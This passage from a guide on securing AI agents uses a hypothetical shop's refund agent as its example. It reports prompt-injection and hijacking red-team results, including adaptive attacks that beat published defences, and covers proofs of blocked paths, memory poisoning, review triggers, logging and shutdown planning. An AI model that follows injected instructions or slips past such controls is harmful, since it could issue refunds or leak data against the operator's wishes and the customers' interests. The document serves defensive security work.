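Even a well-run test shows only how a system handles inputs like the ones tested, and an attacker will look for others. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for that model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on tasks they had set aside. Across five harmful tasks, repeating attacks raised the average success rate from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25.

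An agent can have a low average attack success rate and still be vulnerable to an attack that nearly always works. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a public contest in which participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Just over 60,000 of them succeeded, or about 3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the contest's data, and its attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against every agent they tested. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to beat 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero.

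These results come from models that developers have since replaced, and newer models resist attacks better. But NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which participants made more than 250,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against each of 13 frontier models.

### Showing that no path exists

Inspecting the code can support a stronger claim than testing the model. The refund tool takes the account from the login, so no message can make the model supply someone else's account, even in an attack that nobody has thought of yet.

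A claim about a system's limits depends on an accurate and complete description of the system. Li and colleagues proved that PACE can cut paths from untrusted text to unsafe actions, but the proof covers only paths included in the developers' descriptions of the tools. The proof also applies to a strict configuration, while all their experiments used a looser one that can restore a tool call after blocking it. A team that relies on a proof should check that its system uses the configuration the proof covers.

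Attack tests remain useful even when there is a proof. Garby and colleagues built a banking agent in their formally verified language, and attacks still succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. For the shop, the team can establish by inspection whether the model could ever cause a refund on a stranger's order, and estimate by testing how often it mistakes a late parcel for a damaged one.

### How limits erode

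A design that was safe at launch may not stay safe. Willison (2025) recommends Johann Rehberger's essay on the "normalization of deviance", Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when organisations relax their safety standards without immediate harm. The lower standards become part of the culture until something goes wrong. Willison had long worried that people might not care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm.

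Limits can also weaken without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose employees ask for a free-text "notes" field in version A so that they can see the customer's complaint. This is harmless while only people read it. A year later, another team passes the notes to a model that can issue vouchers, and text written by strangers can now influence whether it issues one.

Broadening a tool can have the same effect. If the refund tool gains an option to give store credit, the old caps may not cover it. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data, and advises companies to block the new action until its owner has reviewed it. Two tools that are safe separately may also be dangerous together, such as one that reads private data and one that sends messages outside the company.

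Memory lets text from one request influence another. If the shop switched it on to serve regular customers better, a customer's lie in March could affect a refund in May. *PerMIT* records where each stored item came from. When the user confirms a fact, the system makes a new, trusted copy and leaves the original marked as untrusted. This suits a personal assistant, but the shop can't let customers confirm their own claims.

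Replacing the model doesn't change the limits set in code, but it may change any decision left to the model. The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that NIST tested resisted old attacks much better than its predecessor, so anyone testing only those attacks could easily have missed that new ones succeeded. In the later contest, attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A team that upgrades to a stronger model therefore learns little by rerunning the attacks that beat the old one.

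### What should trigger a new review

OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, access to data, autonomy or a new environment to run in. A European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), includes principles on documenting models and prompts and on monitoring a system's behaviour. The consultancy Management Solutions says in its summary, *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, that organisations should treat a major update as a significant change and reassess security.

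The shop could turn this into a short list:

| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new output field or permitted value | Every program and model that reads it, and all the new combinations |
| A new tool, or a change to a tool's code or description | The list of actions, the caps, and combinations with other tools |
| A new source of text, or memory | Every path from that text to an action |
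| A new model, prompt or provider | Accuracy on past requests, newly written attacks, and which schema rules the provider enforces |
| A higher cap, or one approval fewer | The most the shop could lose in a month |

People under pressure forget to check lists, but the shop's release software can enforce part of this one by rejecting any version whose schema, tools or model differ from those in the last review.

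### Records, monitoring and a fallback

When something goes wrong, the shop needs to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI's minimum record covers who started the task, which agent acted, the relevant context and policy, the action and its destination, any approvals or blocks, and the result. For version A, a single row could hold the account, the model and prompt versions, the three fields, the rule that the code applied and the amount paid. The customer's message is more sensitive, so the shop might store it separately and delete it sooner. Once the message is deleted, nobody can rerun the request to correct a mistake.

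A team can spot trouble early with simple counts. If "arrived damaged" normally accounts for 10% of requests and rises to 25% in a week, the courier may have had an accident, or customers may be sharing a message that works. A sudden rise in blocked outputs or in accounts that reach their cap is also worth investigating.

If the model in Version A fails or someone finds a serious flaw, code can easily switch to the web form with menus and send anything unusual to employees. Version B could fall back to telling customers how to request a refund themselves. Include Security recommends this kind of guidance as an alternative to giving a chatbot access to sensitive functions.

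Switching off the model may not be enough. OpenAI warns that stopping a task can leave its credentials valid, and that revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. At Cline, the exposed npm credential stayed active after the maintainers removed the issue sorter. The shop should decide in advance who can stop the model, who can revoke its access to the refund system, and what must happen before either is restored. It could practise by using only the menus for one quiet morning each month.
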